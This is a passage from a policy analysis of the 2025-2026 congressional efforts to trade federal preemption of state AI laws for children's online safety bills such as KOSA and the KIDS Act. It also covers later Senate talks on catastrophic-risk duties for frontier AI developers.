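Opponents in both parties saw the provision as a favor to the companies that wanted it. Hawley told an interviewer that interest in the moratorium was "being driven by big tech and Silicon Valley", as quoted in The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025). He admitted that some states probably had "some crazy regulation out there", but thought that was what federalism was for. He also said that the states protecting children from pornographers and traffickers were mostly Republican. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called preemption "a subsidy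 to Big Tech". Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and Trump ally, also saw it as a favor to the industry.

At a House hearing on the risks of chatbots on November 18, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said she could not reconcile the hearing with the leadership's plan to block state laws on the same subject. She told Republicans, "Let's just say in public what you are pushing in private" (Common Dreams, 2025). Two days later Senator Ed Markey, also a Massachusetts Democrat, urged Senate Democrats to oppose the entire defense bill, which he expected to contain the preemption provision (Office of Sen. Markey, 2025). His letter is a bad sign for the trade because he was a lead sponsor of COPPA 2.0, one of the bills that leaders might have offered to win Democratic votes.

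Representative Doris Matsui of California and 80 other House Democrats, including Trahan, wrote to congressional leaders on November 26. They accused the provision's backers of trying to "quietly jam through" an idea that the Senate had rejected 99 to 1, and they also opposed the draft executive order (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). They listed children's online safety among the problems that states were addressing, but did not discuss the children's bills as part of a trade. The letter clearly shows that they opposed a moratorium without federal protections, but it is only weak evidence of how they would have responded to a better offer.

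The industry's spending shows that some AI companies and investors expected to benefit from preemption. It doesn't show that the public would lose, since a company can profit from good policy. Hawley and Trahan's charge is strongest against a moratorium with nothing attached. It is weaker against a package with the Senate's duty of care, which would have put real obligations on social media companies while relieving AI companies of others. Their case would have been stronger against a package with the House version of KOSA, which would have imposed lighter duties and also freed companies from some state child safety laws.

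### The free speech objection

Free speech advocates opposed the trade for the opposite reason, that the children's bills would regulate too much. They objected when the White House revived it in June 2026, as The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* reported. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, agreed that companies needed relief from state AI laws. But *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption* (Loesel, 2026) went through the bills one at a time and argued that a victory on these terms would be "paid for with Americans' freedom to speak online".

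Loesel argues that under the Senate's KOSA, platforms could not know which design features the FTC would blame for a teenager's anxiety, so they would hide or age-restrict lawful speech to be safe. The App Store Accountability Act would make every user prove their age, even to download a weather app or a Bible. The NO FAKES Act, which would give people a federal right over digital copies of their voice and likeness, would encourage platforms to remove satire before checking whether it is lawful. He also objects to the GUARD Act, which some groups wanted to add, because it would require adults to verify their age to use a companion chatbot. In return, the administration would get "a narrow, still undefined preemption of state AI laws".

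KOSA's supporters reply that its duty of care covers how companies design their products, not what users say. That distinction is fairly convincing for endless scroll or late-night notifications, but less so for recommendation algorithms, because changing an algorithm to reduce anxiety also changes which posts people see. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, but that ruling doesn't settle whether Congress can require them for every app.

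Loesel was writing about the 2026 package. His free speech objection to KOSA would have been weaker against the House version of November 2025, which had no duty of care. But parents called that version watered down because of this omission, so restoring the duty of care to satisfy them would have brought back the objection.

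## Whether the trade could win votes: the evidence of 2026

The White House and Republican leaders in Congress tried the trade again in 2026, and Blackburn herself was leading the talks by June. They never brought a combined package to a vote, so nobody can count its supporters. But negotiators revealed more about their terms than they had in 2025, and both chambers acted on the children's bills separately. These events offer evidence on three disputed questions: whether child safety provisions win votes for AI preemption, whether child safety bills need preemption to pass, and whether the House and Senate could agree on what protections children would get.

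### Do child safety provisions bring votes to AI preemption?

Republican leaders first considered adding preemption to the KIDS Act, the House package of children's online safety bills. Sacks, Scalise, Johnson and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spent much of a week in March planning this, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* (2026), which drew on Washington Post reporting. They discussed including the NO FAKES Act, on digital replicas of people, to win over Blackburn, who had fought in 2025 for a Tennessee law on the same subject. That might have won her vote, but the leaders had no plan for winning the seven Democratic votes they needed in the Senate. Representative Ted Lieu of California, who chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, said there had been "zero engagement" from Republicans.

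Blackburn published her own draft on March 18. It would place a duty of care on AI developers, as Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) reported. An analysis by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), notes that the draft would override certain state AI rules but let states set stronger protections than the federal law. The draft would therefore offer rather little to companies that want a single national set of rules.

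The White House released its framework for a national AI law two days later. In the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026), Scalise, Johnson, Guthrie and two other committee chairmen welcomed it as a roadmap that would give innovators "much-needed certainty" while "prioritizing kids' online safety". They did not name a children's bill or say which state laws Congress should override.

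In June, Blackburn's office said she was negotiating a package with the White House that included the Senate's KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification requirements, according to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws*. In return, Congress would preempt some state AI laws, though her office ruled out "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety". This package included the duty of care that the House bills of 2025 lacked, so it is a fairer test of the trade than the attempt in the defense bill.

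The offer clearly won over Blackburn, who had done more than any other Republican to defeat the first moratorium, but no Democrat publicly joined her. Blumenthal, KOSA's lead Democratic sponsor, was perhaps the most likely to accept its passage in exchange for preemption. Instead he warned that the White House might form "an alliance with big tech", as Axios reported. Cantwell said there was no need to tie children's safety "to bad AI policy". Neither senator had a final text to judge, and politicians often reject an offer before accepting a better one. Still, if Blumenthal would not take the deal, the seven Democratic votes it needed would have been hard to find.

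One Democrat, Lori Trahan, did accept preemption that summer, but on different terms. She had attacked the leadership's plan in November 2025, then wrote a draft with Republican Jay Obernolte of California that would preempt state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In exchange, certain AI developers would have to address risks before releasing their models. The draft had no children's package. Groups that wanted states to remain free to regulate received it poorly, so it does not show that federal AI rules could have won enough votes either.

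The White House had trouble agreeing on what it wanted. *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* (Zweifel-Keegan) reported that its officials met conservative child safety advocates and companies including Apple, Meta and Google in June, but would not say which children's bills they supported. Later that month, Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* reported that White House factions disagreed about how broad the preemption should be and that child safety groups were still uncomfortable with overriding state laws at all. Narrower preemption would reassure these groups but give AI companies less reason to want the deal.

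*Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) reports that Trump met Cruz and Blackburn in the Oval Office on July 20 and did not endorse Blackburn's package. Anonymous sources told Politico that Cruz doubted it could pass the Senate, though Punchbowl News later reported that he would back it. Duball attributes some of the hesitation to the House, which had its own children's package and AI draft. The two chambers had 33 shared working days left that year.

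### Do child safety bills need preemption to pass?

In March, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the KIDS Act 28 to 24, with every Democrat opposed, as Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* reported. Democrats repeated their December objections to the missing duty of care and the limits on stronger state laws. During the same session, the Senate passed its own version of COPPA 2.0 by unanimous consent, and Guthrie withdrew the House version so the parties could keep negotiating.

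In June, Guthrie and Pallone reached a compromise on the KIDS Act that left out AI preemption and allowed states to go further than the federal standard. The House passed it 267 to 117 on June 29 under a fast-track procedure, with 11 votes more than the required two-thirds of those voting. Republicans won 220 House seats in 2024, so at least 47 Democrats voted for the bill.

It is tempting to conclude that removing preemption produced the extra votes. But the clause that Democrats attacked in March covered state child safety laws, not AI laws in general. House leaders had talked about adding AI preemption to the package, but members do not appear to have voted on a version that contained it, so they never had the chance to reject it. The negotiators also changed much else, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026):

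- They added data privacy protections for minors and a federal registry of data brokers.
- They no longer required platforms' policies on harm to take technical feasibility into account.
- They removed a parental consent requirement for safeguards and parental tools.
- They removed a clause saying that the bill did not require platforms to weaken security tools such as encryption.

Pallone had opposed the March version and negotiated the June one, and some Democrats would probably have followed him whatever the changes were.

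The reasons members gave are more informative than the totals, because they show that at least some Democrats on both sides of the vote cared about state authority. Lieu, who voted yes, told Politico that the bill made federal preemption a floor and not a ceiling (*Kids’ safety package wins House approval*, 2026). Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York voted no, citing a warning from 45 attorneys general that the KIDS Act could limit states' power to enforce stronger protections. The attorneys general had written in May, before the compromise, so she presumably doubted that the new wording solved the problem. Both members were talking about child safety laws, which even supporters of AI preemption usually offered to exempt.

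The Senate also moved its bill separately. Cruz canceled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On August 5 his committee approved KOSA unanimously (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had refused to link child safety to preemption, so a unanimous vote would have been very unlikely if the bill had also overridden state AI laws.

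Children's bills could pass a committee or a chamber without AI preemption, as KOSA did in 2024, but they could not pass both chambers in the same form. If preemption had any value to KOSA's supporters, it would have been as a way to overcome the disagreement between the chambers.

### Can the chambers agree on what children would get?

A week before the House vote, Blumenthal called the revised bill "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). He and Blackburn objected above all to its lack of a duty of care. The House bill still required only "reasonable policies" against a shorter list of harms.

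The House negotiators strengthened their version. The earlier text would have required platforms to offer controls over design features that result in compulsive use, while the new text covers features that encourage it. A video app would find it harder to exclude autoplay by arguing that nobody had proved it caused compulsive viewing. However, platforms would still have no general obligation to make their products safer.

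Pallone said states could impose the duty of care that the compromise lacked. He told the House that it was written to let them enforce stronger laws, "including those with a duty of care". Under his approach, a thirteen-year-old would get the basic federal protections everywhere but be covered by a duty of care only in states that enacted one.

This makes the House compromise awkward to combine with AI preemption. If a state imposed a duty of care on chatbot companies, Congress would have to exempt that law from the AI provision too, as with California's SB 243. AI companies would then still face different state rules for chatbots, one of the products states were most eager to regulate.

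Cantwell doubted that the House bill, even without an AI provision, would protect state action. She told reporters that its preemption language would have prevented landmark social media cases in California. Pallone and Cantwell could both be partly right if the clause protects new state statutes more clearly than it protects lawsuits under older, general law, which parents and attorneys general rely on.

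House leaders had constitutional reasons for resisting a duty of care, the provision child safety groups wanted most, but leaving it out did not satisfy free speech groups. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression still opposed the House bill, saying it would give officials "unprecedented power to reshape the internet".

The White House might have broken this deadlock. Blackburn said in June that it had "signaled its support for the duty of care", and House Republican leaders would have found it harder to keep rejecting a provision that Trump had publicly endorsed. This is probably the best argument for the trade as it stood in 2026. KOSA's Senate sponsors already had the votes in their own chamber but lacked influence over the House, and accepting some AI preemption could have won them Trump's help there. But Trump made no endorsement on July 20, and adding preemption would have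 risked the Democratic votes that KOSA already had.

### The search for a different trade, September to December

In September, Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, worked on a Senate bill that offered a different concession in return for preemption. It would override state AI laws and place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models. Unlike the duty in KOSA, this one would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and Cruz mentioned biological and nuclear threats. In *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, Rozen (2026) reported, citing Senate aides and a lobbyist, that the government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. As in 2025, the negotiators published no text.

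Klobuchar's part in the talks suggests that rules for AI developers could attract Democrats whom a children's package had not. But the political situation had changed over the summer, which makes the two offers hard to compare. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned with a warning that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites sources who said his resignation largely motivated the bill. The senators may have turned to catastrophic risk because it had become urgent, not because they thought the children's bills had failed as an incentive.

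Some opponents of preemption in 2025 also resisted the new offer. On September 16, two of them, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, joined AI safety groups in a letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026). They asked for binding federal standards that states could exceed, and said Congress should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Cantwell had also raised concerns about the talks. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29.

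Senators also turned to the defense bill again, this time to pass child safety measures without AI preemption. In June, Chuck Grassley of Iowa and Dick Durbin of Illinois, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee, filed two measures as amendments to the fiscal 2027 NDAA. The STOP CSAM Act would let victims sue companies that host child sexual abuse material, and the DEFIANCE Act targets sexually explicit deepfakes made without consent. The Senate must still choose to consider a filed amendment and then adopt it.

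The House passed its version of the NDAA in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). If two supporters had switched sides, it would have failed. A final version usually attracts more Democrats, but a margin that small leaves leaders little room for a provision that divides their own party. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*) were still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's version. No final text appears to have come out by early December, so the fate of the two child safety measures was still unclear.

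The House and Senate do not appear to have settled their dispute over KOSA by then either. If they don't settle it before this Congress ends in early January, both the KIDS Act and the Senate bill will expire, and their sponsors will have to start again in a new Congress controlled by Democrats.

Members of Congress have meanwhile proposed federal AI rules without a general override of state law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws, which the paper calls "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". One of the bills is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. She and Obernolte wrote the earlier version, which was the June draft with three years of preemption. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised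 bill, but Trahan says they are still talking.

These bills are better evidence of what Democrats now want than of what Republicans would accept. Celeste Maloy of Utah, who backs a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, is the only Republican among the five members named as sponsors. Democrats will still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and they will need Trump's signature unless they can override a veto. Republicans will therefore be able to ask for preemption again.
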